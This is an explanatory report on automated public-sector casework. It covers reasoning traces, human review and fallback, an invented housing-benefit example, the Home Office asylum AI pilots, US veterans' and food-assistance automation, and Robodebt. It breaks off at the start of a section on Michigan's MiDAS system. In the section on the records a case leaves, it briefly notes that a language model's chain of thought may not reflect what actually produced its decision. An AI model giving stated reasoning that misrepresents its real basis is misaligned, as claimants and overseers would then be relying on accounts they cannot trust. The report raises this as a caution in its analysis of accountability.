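# Reasoning Traces and Human Fallbacks in Automated Public-Sector Casework

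## What automated casework is and how a case passes through it

Automated casework is the use of software for one or more steps in handling a person's case with a public body, from reading documents to deciding the case and notifying the person. Such cases include benefit and pension claims, asylum applications and requests for tax relief. The software includes expert systems, which turn practitioners' rules and procedures into programs and have existed for decades, as Shorey notes in *AI and Government Workers* (2025), a survey of state and local government in the United States. It also includes language models, which generate text from patterns learned in very large collections of writing. These attracted wide interest in public offices only after easy-to-use products appeared in 2023.

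*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts these systems into five types: hand-coded rules, learned models that experts can inspect, learned models that they cannot, general-purpose models, and agents. Three broader groups are enough for following a single claim. A fixed-rule program follows instructions that people wrote. A statistical model derives its rule from past cases and returns a score or a category. A language model, usually trained by an outside supplier, takes in text and returns text. If it has access to other systems, it can also work as an agent, looking up records and taking several steps in a row.

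### One claim, from form to appeal

*Managing Administrative Law Cases using an Adaptable Model-driven Norm-enforcing Tool* (Steketee, Verheijen and van Binsbergen, 2025) draws on interviews with seven people at four organisations that handle such cases or turn laws into working procedures. The interviews showed a common pattern in which someone asks for a decision, the organisation gathers information and decides, and then it reports back. An objection starts the process again.

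Housing benefit, which local councils in Britain pay towards people's rent, follows this pattern. In an invented example that simplifies the rules, Daniel Marsh is 46, lives alone in supported housing and takes home £150 a week from a part-time job. His eligible rent, the part that the benefit can cover, is £180 a week.

Daniel fills in an online form and uploads his tenancy agreement and a payslip. At this intake stage, a fixed-rule program checks for empty fields and impossible dates. A statistical model can sort new claims by likely difficulty, and a language model can answer Daniel's questions about the form in plain language. Shorey points out that older chatbots match keywords to answers that staff wrote beforehand, which makes them limited but accurate, whereas nobody checks a generated answer before the claimant reads it. A caseworker interviews people who cannot manage the form.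 Online intake also moves work onto claimants, who now enter data and scan documents themselves, tasks that caseworkers once helped them with.

The payslip shows £600 for four weeks, and the council needs the amount and the period as data. A fixed-rule program can copy both from a standard layout. A statistical model can recognise the characters on a scanned page and classify the page as a payslip. A language model can find the same facts in an unfamiliar layout or in a letter from the employer. This is the main reason to use one at this stage, but the extraction can also change a fact's meaning. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) gives the example of employment status, which may appear in a file as a plain declaration, a denial, or only a hint in someone's finances. A caseworker compares the extracted figures with the document.

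Next the council gathers evidence from elsewhere. Much of this is fixed-rule data matching. The Department for Work and Pensions' *LA Welfare Direct 2/2025* (2025), a bulletin for councils, describes a service that compares councils' housing-benefit data with other government records and generates a referral where they disagree. Councils also receive automated notices when a claimant's other benefits end, according to the department's *LA Welfare Direct 11/2025* (2025). A statistical model can rank claims by how likely they are to contain a mistake, and a language model can summarise the file and draft a request for missing papers. The caseworker phones the employer, or judges whether Daniel's explanation of a mismatch is credible.

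Assessment applies the rules to the facts. The council compares Daniel's income with his applicable amount, which, as Bradford Council's *Housing Benefit Decision Notice frequently asked questions* explains, is the weekly sum the government thinks a household needs for basic living costs. Daniel's is £100. The council disregards £10 of his earnings and takes 65 pence off the benefit for each remaining pound above the applicable amount:

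£180 − 0.65 × (£150 − £10 − £100) = £154 a week

A fixed-rule program does this exactly. The prototype that Steketee and colleagues built for relief from municipal taxes works similarly. It treats a grant as compliant only when income is at or below a limit, accepts "unknown" for missing facts, and can display each step that led to the case's current state. A statistical model could estimate how past caseworkers would have decided, but Leonelli warns that past decisions and the legal criteria may diverge in exactly the cases where the difference matters. A language model can write a plausible assessment, but there is no guarantee that it followed those criteria. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), on child welfare work, found that language models on their own did not replicate caseworkers' iterative and procedural way of deciding. The arithmetic in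 Daniel's case is very different from child protection work, but deciding whether a friend who often stays overnight counts as his partner is more like it, because the caseworker has to weigh evidence.

The assessment, in this case £154 a week from 6 July, becomes a decision when a person or program with legal authority adopts it. A fixed-rule program can adopt a result when every condition is met. A council could also connect a statistical or language model so that its output took effect directly, though the law might not allow this. Otherwise, a caseworker approves or changes the result. A decision against the person, such as a refusal, a suspension or a debt, is called an adverse action.

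Daniel then receives a notice. Under *The Housing Benefit Regulations 2006*, a notice to someone in his position must include his eligible rent, the weekly benefit, the first day of entitlement, his applicable amount and how it was calculated, and his earnings and other income. It must also tell him how to ask for written reasons, a revision or an appeal. If the council decides that it has overpaid him and can recover the money, the council must also tell him the reason, the amount, how it was calculated and the weeks concerned. A fixed-rule template can fill in all of this. A language model can make the wording plainer, but may add a reason that played no part in the calculation. A statistical model can do little beyond flagging letters that look unusual. The caseworker checks the letter and answers questions about it. Claimants may be asked to check it too. Wandsworth Council's *Housing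 Benefit claim decision* page asks people to read the whole notice and report anything wrong within one month.

Bradford Council describes payments made every two or four weeks in arrears, in some cases directly to the landlord. Daniel receives £616 for four weeks. A program schedules the transfer, a statistical model can flag an unusual payment, and a language model can explain the amount to Daniel. If a payment goes to the wrong account, a caseworker sorts it out.

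If Daniel disagrees with the decision, Sandwell Council's procedure gives him one calendar month to ask for an explanation or written reasons, ask the council to look again, or appeal. If the council does not change its decision, an independent tribunal hears the appeal. At this stage a program can redo the calculation with corrected figures, a statistical model can sort incoming challenges by subject, and a language model can summarise the file. A caseworker reconsiders the facts and the rule. The caseworker needs the case as it stood when it was decided, so the prototype that Steketee and colleagues built records which version of the rules each case uses.

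### Who decides

How much power a program has over a case depends on where the council places it. In the first arrangement, the software assists a caseworker. It reads Daniel's payslip, and the caseworker works out the award. In the second, it selects cases for attention or recommends an outcome. Shorey reports that the US Social Security Administration, for instance, uses a predictive model to pick out disability claims that are very likely to succeed and send them for faster human review. In the third, the software decides alone. If it also notifies the person, and no human is involved at any stage, the arrangement is called end-to-end automation.

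The third arrangement has legal consequences. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated when no person plays a meaningful part in making it. The UK data protection regulator's draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026) uses the term "automated decision-making" only for such decisions that have significant effects. A payslip reader that only assists a caseworker is automated casework, but not automated decision-making in this sense. In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025) requires express legislative authority for a system that itself makes an administrative decision. The note adds that risk grows with the amount of human thought a decision needs, and gives discretion and evaluative judgement as typical examples.

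A tool that only recommends can in effect come to decide, without any change to the software. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a benefits tool that a public algorithm register lists as decision support, with a caseworker making the final decision. One participant in the study objected that the register could not show the conditions under which caseworkers decide, such as whether they are short of time or must justify any departure from the recommendation to quality-assurance staff. The participant was raising a possibility, without a count of how often caseworkers deferred to the recommendation. Still, the concern shows why a label such as "decision support" cannot establish whether a council's tool recommends or in effect decides.

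Systems that decide alone usually do so for only some cases. Exception routing sends the rest to staff. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) describes how the US Veterans Benefits Administration grants some survivors' claims automatically from start to finish and passes those that its rules cannot grant to claims processors. Daniel's council might route a claim to a caseworker when the pay period is illegible, when the data match finds a second job, or when the calculation comes to zero. This routing catches only the exceptions that the software can detect. If the software misread Daniel's four-week payslip as a two-week one, it would calculate his pay as £300 a week, an ordinary figure, and award him £56.50 without sending the claim to a caseworker.

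Human review is a caseworker's check of a system's output during normal operation, such as comparing the payslip with the extracted figure before approving the award. It is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Human fallback means the people, powers and procedures for handling cases when the system fails or cannot handle them. Exception routing is its everyday form. If the council discovers that its software has misread pay periods for a month, it will also need staff who can still assess claims by hand, a list of the affected cases, and the legal power to replace the decisions. In the 2026 edition of its guidance note, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel asks officials preparing legislation to consider whether a claimant can seek further review of a decision that a person has substituted for the system's.

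### The records a case leaves

A reasoning trace is any record of the steps between the evidence in a case and its outcome. The two main kinds are the chain of thought, which a language model writes, and the rule trace, which a rule engine produces. Councils also keep records of what the system did and what they decided, and they send the claimant an explanation. People often call all of these "the reasons", although they are different things.

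| Term | Meaning | Lines from Daniel's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The text a language model writes while working towards an answer | "The total is £600 and the period runs from 1 to 28 June, so weekly pay is £150." |
| Rule trace | The list of rules a program applied, with the inputs and result of each | "Rule 7, earnings disregard: £150 in, £140 out. Rule 9, excess over applicable amount: £140 and £100 in, £40 out." |
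| Execution log | The time-stamped record of what the system did: documents read, tools called, model version used, outputs produced | "3 July, 10:42:07. Opened payslip; ran extraction model 4.2; returned £600, four weeks." |
| Decision record | The record made at the time of decision: outcome, evidence, rule, authority, limits and route of challenge | "£154 a week from 6 July; payslip and tenancy agreement; rules version 12; approved by N. Shah. Employer not contacted; challenge by 10 August." |
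| Statement of reasons | The explanation sent to the person affected | "We reduced your benefit by £26 a week because your counted earnings are £40 above your applicable amount." |

A rule trace comes from the calculation itself, so it shows how the program reached its result from the inputs it had. It does not show whether those inputs were true. After the misread payslip, for example, the trace would list £300 a week and show a correct calculation from that figure. A chain of thought, by contrast, is text that the model generates, and Rystrøm and colleagues caution that such text may not reflect the underlying basis of a decision, however authoritative it sounds. Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the output.

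An explanation has recourse validity if changing what it cites could change the decision. Daniel's statement has it, because if his earnings fell to £110 a week, the reduction would disappear and he would receive the full £180. A letter that cited the date of his tenancy as the reason would lack it, because no other date would change the sum.

Some designs combine the two kinds of trace. Leonelli proposes using a language model only to extract facts and a Bayesian network, which maps variables and the probabilities that link them, to draw the conclusion. In his hypothetical benefit claim, the file contains strong evidence that the applicant is unemployed but leaves income unclear. The network flags the mismatch, the language model rereads the income evidence, and the finished trace lists a probability for each legal condition and a probability of 0.87 for eligibility. An applicant could then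 dispute a single line of the trace. The design remains a proposal, and Leonelli says that how to convert a language model's output into sound probabilities is an unsolved problem.

### Three kinds of error

Because the payslip was misread, Daniel receives £56.50 a week instead of the £154 he is entitled to. A wrong outcome can come from a false fact, as here, or from a mistake in applying the rule.

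An outcome can also be correct when the reasons or the notice are defective. Daniel receives the correct £154, but the letter omits his weekly earnings, which the regulations require it to include. He loses no money that week, but he cannot check the figure, and if his hours change he may not realise that the award is out of date. A council that counts only wrong payments will miss this error.

The hardest error to see in the records is an unlawful rule applied correctly. Suppose the council's policy gives the £10 earnings disregard only to people in permanent jobs, but the law makes no such distinction. Daniel's contract is temporary. The program reads it correctly, withholds the disregard and awards £147.50, and every line of the rule trace matches the policy. The £6.50 he loses each week shows up only when someone compares the policy with the law. A rule that looks neutral may also be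 unlawful in its effects. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a program that declines benefits after six months of continuous unemployment, which may discriminate against women on maternity leave. Leonelli adds that a tidy trace can make matters worse, because officials may trust a structured record of a badly specified rule more than they would trust a language model's bare answer.

How an error spreads depends on the software. A fixed-rule program processes cases the same way whenever the relevant inputs are the same, so the faulty disregard costs every temporary worker in Daniel's position £6.50 a week until someone changes the rule. This consistency also makes the error easier to repair, because the council can find the people affected by searching its records for temporary contracts. A statistical model, once trained, also returns the same score for the same inputs, but its mistakes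 may be concentrated in particular groups. Rystrøm and colleagues note that a simple model can often reach acceptable performance most easily by fitting the majority and neglecting minorities and unusual cases.

A language model's errors can vary between cases that look alike to a caseworker. The model responds to wording and layout, and many systems choose words partly at random, so two payslips with identical pay may produce different figures, as may two readings of the same payslip. For this reason, Leonelli argues that a language model cannot guarantee stable assessments across similar cases, though he bases this on how the models work and does not measure it. He also warns that errors can be systematic, because an extraction process may repeatedly miss the same kind of phrase. For Daniel's council, one correctly read payslip is therefore weak evidence about the next, and staff have to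 check a sample of the original payslips because a search for matching inputs will not find every misreading.

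## Counting time saved against errors made

Checking original documents takes staff time, and saving staff time is a common reason for buying the software. The time saved on ordinary cases therefore has to make up for both the checking and the consequences of the cases that go wrong. The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has published figures on time saved and errors made for two tools that use language models.

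### The Home Office pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers trials of two AI tools between May and December 2024. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short document. Asylum Policy Search is a chat interface that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in claimants' home countries. In each trial, some caseworkers used the tool while a comparison group worked as usual, and both groups logged details of every case.

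| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Two eight-week phases, May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Offices | Two | Two others |
| Caseworkers using the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Comparison group | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

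The summaries saved 23 minutes, or 32%, which implies that the comparison group spent about 72 minutes on a transcript. Of the 37 minutes saved with policy search, 12 were saved before the interview and 25 while the caseworker was writing the decision. The two policy-search groups had a similar mix of nationalities and grounds for asylum, so easier cases probably do not explain the 37-minute saving. The Home Office did not publish an equivalent comparison of cases for the summaries.

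Caseworkers reported their own times, and the Home Office chose the four offices because they were available. It does not say that it assigned caseworkers to the groups at random, so the people with the tool may have been faster to begin with.

Technical specialists read every interview summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% because of inaccuracies or missing information, and those cases went ahead without the tool. Of the people who used the remaining summaries, 23% said they were not fully confident in them. Only 26 caseworkers answered the survey that the Home Office analysed, so this figure probably represents six people. The summaries did not reference the relevant place in the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said they saved little time because of this. Policy search did provide references, and users found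 the information and references sufficient for 82% of their queries.

The Home Office concluded that neither tool affected the quality of decisions. Reviewers had used Calibre, the department's quality assurance system, to assess a dip sample (a small selection of finished decisions). They upheld a similar proportion in both groups, and none of the faults they recorded in the summary trial related to the tool. The Home Office gives neither the sample size nor the proportions. The larger problem is that specialists had already removed the summaries they judged faulty, 9% of the total, so the sample cannot show how caseworkers would have decided with them.

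Calibre is also an uncertain measure. *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), John Tuckett's report as the UK's chief inspector of borders and immigration, found that 54% of sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025. The Home Office's analysis for the same period gave 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. A tool could noticeably change the quality of decisions by less than that gap.

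### From the pilot to everyday use

Policy search reached all asylum caseworkers in July 2025. The summarisation tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament by Alex Norris (2026), then the responsible minister. Both were still in use that October, when the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group called for their suspension in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The group identifies the underlying model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, although Sam Illingworth (2026) notes in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that no published government document names the model. The pilot measured software from 2024, not models released in 2026, which may make fewer or different mistakes.

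When an MP asked about the tools' error rates in April 2026, Norris gave the pilot's figure of 9%. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Home Office specialists examined 203 summaries between April and July 2026 and failed 22% at a first assessment. They took 56 summaries to a second stage and failed 30, or 15% of the original sample.

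The specialists applied a different test, so these figures do not prove that the tool got worse. Illingworth quotes the Home Office's explanation that a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or below for consistency. The specialists also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a low score for that alone does not fail it. In the pilot, missing information was a reason for removal. The later test may therefore pass some summaries with missing information and fail some accurate ones that caseworkers would not find useful.

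The change in who receives a faulty summary matters more. Specialists screened every summary in the pilot, but after rollout only 203 were checked, about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases, so the caseworker is now the main safeguard. Norris said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, but Sara Alsherif and Sanjana Deen point out in *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) that nobody requires them to check the summary against its source.

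A summary can save time even if caseworkers still read the whole transcript, because someone who already knows the outline of a case can read 50 pages faster. Caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, so Illingworth goes a little too far in arguing that it saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. Caseworkers may also read faster because they read less carefully, and self-reported times cannot show how much of the 23 minutes comes from each.

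Evidence that decisions have become faster or slower since the rollout is weak. Open Rights Group calculated that average monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the mean time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. This comparison has no control group, and much else had changed. Tuckett reports that the number of cases awaiting a decision fell from 97,787 at the end of 2023 to below 50,000 in November 2025, and that 42% of caseworkers were leaving each year. His inspectors surveyed caseworkers in summer 2025. Of the 137 who gave a view on whether AI tools had made them more productive, 40% agreed and 28% disagreed. Far more of them had used policy search than interview summaries.

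Better evidence may follow. The Home Office says it has committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The chief inspector's office was considering what to inspect in 2027 and had asked Open Rights Group for more information about the tools.

### Working out the net saving

A simple formula puts the minutes and the errors on the same scale:

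Net saving per case = (1 − r) × s − c − e × K

Here r is the share of outputs that are unusable, s is the time a usable one saves, and c is the time spent checking. The tool causes an error that nobody detects before the decision in a share e of cases, and correcting such a case later takes time K.

The values of r and s come from the pilot, but the other inputs are assumptions. The average saving is 0.91 × 23, or 20.9 minutes, if the 23 minutes apply only to usable summaries. If a caseworker spends 5 minutes checking each summary, the saving falls to 15.9 minutes. We also assume that correcting a wrong decision takes 600 minutes (ten hours) of staff time to reopen the file, reconsider the claim and prepare for an appeal. The saving disappears when e reaches 15.9 ÷ 600, about 2.7%, or one case in 38.

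| Change to the example | Minutes left after checking | Undetected error rate at which the saving vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9 | 2.7% |
| Checking takes 15 minutes | 5.9 | 1.0% |
| 22% of summaries are unusable | 12.9 | 2.2% |
| Correction takes 120 minutes | 15.9 | 13.3% |
| Correction takes 1,200 minutes | 15.9 | 1.3% |

Whether the tool saves time overall depends most on how long mistakes take to correct. The department can make quite a few mistakes and still save time if a colleague notices each one soon after the letter goes out, but very few if the cases reach a tribunal. With 22% of summaries unusable, the saving disappears once about one faulty summary in ten leads to a wrong decision that staff must later correct. Nobody has published that proportion for the Home Office tool, and automation bias is some reason to expect that caseworkers will miss some faults.

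The pilot was too small to detect an error rate of 2.7%. In the routine checks for the year to October 2025 that Tuckett reports, reviewers rated 6% of decisions as unsatisfactory and wrong. If the same rate had held in the summary pilot, and reviewers had examined all 429 logged cases, chance alone could have moved the difference between the groups by about five percentage points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 8.7%, reviewers would need to examine about 1,500 decisions in each group. The routine checks covered 3,040 decisions that year, so if the department had given the tool to a random half of its caseworkers, those checks could have provided most of the evidence.

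The term e should include only the errors that the tool adds. Caseworkers made many mistakes without it. Of the refusals that a Home Office unit withdrew before appeal in 2024, 74% were incorrect or partly flawed. A tool that drew attention to overlooked evidence could reduce errors, which would make e negative and increase the saving. The formula also assumes that errors arrive at a steady rate. When one faulty rule applies to everyone, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering benefit debts, the number of cases needing correction can rise suddenly.

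### Costs outside the department

So far K has included only the department's own staff. A person who is wrongly refused may have to appeal, and asylum appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average in April 2025, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. *UK*, a country update from the European Council on Refugees and Exiles, records that more than 80,000 people were waiting for an appeal at the end of that year.

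Suppose a tool causes one extra wrongful refusal in every 100 cases, and each person wrongly refused waits 50 weeks for an appeal. Averaged over all 100 claimants, the extra wait is three and a half days each. The department saves at most 23 minutes per case. An evaluation should report these figures separately, because a minute of a caseworker's time is not interchangeable with a day of a claimant's uncertainty. It should also count tribunal hours, legal help and the cost of housing people while they wait.

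An agency spends no time correcting an error that nobody challenges. If a claimant cannot find a lawyer or misses the deadline, the formula still counts the full time saved, even though the person has lost the claim. An agency that counts only staff time will therefore find automation more worthwhile where appeals are harder to bring. It can avoid this bias by sampling finished decisions, including those that nobody has appealed, provided that reviewers check them against the original evidence.

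### Veterans' claims in the United States

The US Veterans Benefits Administration had the same problems with older technology. In December 2021 it began using a rules-based search engine to collect blood-pressure readings and prescriptions from veterans' medical records into a summary sheet. A caseworker then decided how severe the condition was, which determines the veteran's monthly payment. The agency started with high blood pressure because the criteria for rating it are objective.

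VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) reviewed 60 of the first 183 claims. Inspectors found duplicate, incorrect or missing evidence on 28 of the 60 sheets, and judged that caseworkers had decided 16 of the 60 claims (27%) wrongly. One sheet listed oxygen levels as blood-pressure readings and dated a reading 57 years before the veteran was born. Another sheet showed two readings from a single day and omitted a third. The caseworker, who appears to have relied on those two, granted an increase that the full evidence did not support.

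The inspectors attributed the wrong decisions mainly to guidance from the agency's automation office, so 27% is not the software's error rate. That guidance differed from the official manual on how to identify the prevailing reading and when to order a medical examination. The inspectors also did not review a matching sample of claims that staff had processed the traditional way, so the figure cannot show whether automation made decisions worse.

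The evidence against the summary sheets is stronger. Caseworkers told the inspectors that the sheets helped less than expected, because they still had to verify the contents and search other records. In the formula, this checking can use up the whole saving even if nobody makes an error. The agency's internal reviewers had reported 100% accuracy for sheets that the inspectors found deficient. A contractor later found deficiencies in every sheet it examined.

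The agency also could not say whether the project had sped up claims processing. A senior technology official said in August 2022 that measuring the effect would take more time, more claims and comparison studies. Any improvement might have come from giving these claims priority, an advantage that would shrink as automation spread to more claims.

By January 2023 the agency had added 56 more diagnostic codes and extended automated processing to eight regional offices. It had replaced the internal review with one by the contractor. When the report came out that September, the agency agreed to improve the technology and keep its guidance consistent. It agreed in part to improve quality assurance, and in principle to adopt measures comparing processing times with and without automation. It asked the inspectors to close all four recommendations, but the inspectors kept them open until they had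 seen enough progress.

Two and a half years later, the department reported much better results. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* describes testimony that Margarita Devlin, a senior benefits official, gave a House committee in March 2026. She said the agency had processed a record 3 million compensation and pension claims in fiscal year 2025, and had completed another 1,418,000 disability claims in fiscal year 2026 by 22 March. Average completion time had fallen by 42% since January 2025, to 81 days, which implies an earlier average of about 140 days. The backlog had fallen by 66%, to below 90,000, and accuracy had reached 93.95%, the highest twelve-month figure in two years.

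Devlin attributed the higher accuracy to AI-assisted tools and the faster service to both automation and "results-driven resource strategies". The reported testimony does not separate these causes. The agency had also improved access to digital records and was changing the system that moves work between offices. Pending survivors' compensation claims fell from 29,299 to 9,349, one of the largest improvements, which Devlin attributed to how resources were prioritised. Automation may well have contributed, because retrieving medical records electronically removes a source of delay, but before-and-after figures cannot isolate its share of the 59-day improvement.

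The agency's 93.95% accuracy figure is issue-based, meaning that reviewers score each question decided within a claim, and a claim may contain several. If errors were independent, about 27% of claims with five issues would contain at least one error at that rate. This happens to match the proportion in the blood-pressure review, but each of those claims had only one issue, and the agency and its inspectors were measuring different things. The agency's figure therefore cannot show that the earlier faults have gone.

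The blood-pressure project's gradual rollout offered a way to learn more. The project began in one office and expanded to four by August 2022 and eight by that December. Inspectors could have compared claims from offices using the tool with claims for the same condition from offices still waiting for it, reviewing both sets against the same manual.

Devlin also told the committee that automation "will not make any decisions and will not deny a claim". The first part is not true of survivors' claims, because the agency's software grants some of them without a caseworker.

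### Catching errors in food assistance

American states have recently begun buying AI to find payment errors. In the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or food stamps, the error rate (the share of benefits overpaid or underpaid) was 10.62% nationally in the 2025 fiscal year. WTOP News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026) reports that a federal law will start charging states for these errors in October 2027. States with rates below 6% will pay nothing, and nine had reached that level. The others will eventually pay 5% of benefit costs if their rate is below 8%, 10% if it is between 8% and 10%, and 15% if it is higher. A very small improvement could therefore lower the share paid by a state just above 10% from 15% to 10% of benefit costs.

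Suzanne Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in tools that analyse cases and flag possible errors. The US business news programme Marketplace described the systems that states were buying in November 2026 as "untested".

Nevada's tool scores cases each month by the likelihood of an error and the money at risk, and caseworkers investigate the highest-ranked ones. SAS (2026), the company that supplies it, says that the state faced a possible $52 million penalty and that caseworkers had identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments from the first two months' results. The company's announcement leaves out most of the figures needed for the formula, including the number of cases investigated, the staff hours spent and the number of cases that turned out to be correct. It also omits underpayments, which count equally towards the error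 rate. Staff might have found almost as much by investigating the same number of cases chosen at random or by the state's previous method.

Florida's machine-learning tool could not have influenced the state's reported SNAP error rates, which run to May 2026, because the state did not sign the contract until 11 September. WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) reports that the legislature set aside $4 million for a vendor to use machine learning on eligibility decisions, and that the effort "appears to have had the opposite effect". The average error rate did rise, from 14.49% in figures running to March to 14.61% in figures running to May, but both figures predate the contract and are a baseline for a later evaluation.

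Overpayments and false flags can also hurt claimants. CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* notes that households must repay overpayments, usually through lower monthly benefits, even though most errors are unintentional. Finding an overpayment early can keep the debt small, but a false flag may mean more paperwork or a delayed or lost payment. The error rate covers only benefits that a state has paid, so it does not rise when a household gives up or is wrongly refused. A state could therefore reduce its penalty by demanding more proof from everyone, even if this turned away people who qualify.

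Of the programmes described here, only the Home Office's has published results from a comparison group, and those date from 2024. The states are well placed to do better because they already check a random sample of food-assistance cases to calculate their error rates. They could have some offices use the flags while others continue as before, then compare payment errors, wrongful refusals and staff hours between the two groups.

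## Large benefit schemes that made systematic errors

In each of three large schemes to stop or recover benefit payments, a single fault affected thousands of people within months, whereas the net-saving formula assumes that errors arrive at a steady rate. Australia ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019. Michigan used a system called MiDAS to make automatic findings of unemployment fraud from 2013 to 2015. After a smaller pilot in 2024, the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), suspended child benefit for almost 24,000 claimants between August and October 2025 based on flight records.

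### Robodebt

In its May 2015 budget, the Australian government announced welfare measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by comparing the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their tax records. According to Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the software took a person's income from their tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and treated any gap between this average and the reported income as a possible overpayment.

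The trouble is that the law based benefit on what someone actually earned in each fortnight. Take a person who earns $26,000 in 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit with no income. Averaging assigns $1,000 to all 26 fortnights. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that the full benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. The software then calculates that the person received too much in each fortnight on benefit:

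0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450

Over 13 fortnights this makes a debt of $5,850. The person reported every fortnight correctly and owes nothing.

Two other people could have the same tax record. All three people below received the full benefit in the second half of the year and reported no income for that period.

| What the person earned | True income per fortnight on benefit | True debt | Debt from averaging |
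|---|---|---|---|
| $26,000 before the claim, nothing after | $0 | $0 | $5,850 |
| $1,000 every fortnight all year | $1,000 | $5,850 | $5,850 |
| Nothing before the claim, $26,000 after | $2,000 | $7,150 | $5,850 |

No software can distinguish these people using only an annual total. Averaging is right for the second person only because that person's pay never changed. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the public inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that stable earnings are unlikely for people outside standard full-time work. Students are especially exposed to averaging errors because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

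Under Robodebt, staff no longer had to establish what someone had earned in each fortnight before the agency claimed a debt. The recipient had to explain the discrepancy, and anyone who didn't owed the calculated amount. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people needed payslips more than five years old. By late 2016 the agency was sending over 20,000 notices a week, according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ.

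In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department warned officials that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way the agency assessed income would not change. Tribunals later rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the agency kept using it. In 2018 the head of the department running the scheme raised concerns about its lawfulness with the chief counsel (National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026). The scheme ended in November 2019, the same month that affected people brought a class action. The government has since accepted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on averaging.

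By then the government had wrongly claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It refunded or cancelled the debts and paid a further $112 million in a settlement that a court approved in 2021. The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen. The documents supported a new allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. This led the government to agree to pay up to another $548.5 million, which Beach approved in June 2026.

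Of the new money, $475 million is for compensation, $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million for administering the payments. About 125,000 people had registered, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026), so administration may cost about $480 per claimant. People who repaid some or all of an unlawful debt can take a fixed $1,750 without further evidence. Those who repaid nothing can receive $1,000 if they show that the claim caused them a loss. Anyone with a larger loss can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for psychiatric injury. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and the individual ones are due to start in mid-2028.

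The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, almost exactly the sum of the wrongly claimed debts and the two settlements. If the figure was calculated this way, it includes about $1 billion that the government never collected and was never owed. Refunds and settlements come to about $1.4 billion, excluding the cost of running the scheme and the inquiry. On either figure the scheme saved no money, and neither includes the harm to the people affected. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to these debts, and the settlement covers bereaved relatives who developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

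The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and made 57 recommendations. Several address how the legal warning disappeared. One would require proposals sent to Cabinet to include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation. Others would have the agency bring significant tribunal rulings to senior officials and have the tribunal publish its first-instance decisions on important points of social security law. For automated decisions, the commission recommended a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation on departmental websites, and the release of business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. An expert could have found Robodebt's fault by reading the averaging rule, without examining individual cases.

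### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency spent about $47 million on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which replaced an ageing mainframe in October 2013. The agency expected MiDAS to lower running costs, make staff more productive and reduce payments to people who did not qualify.

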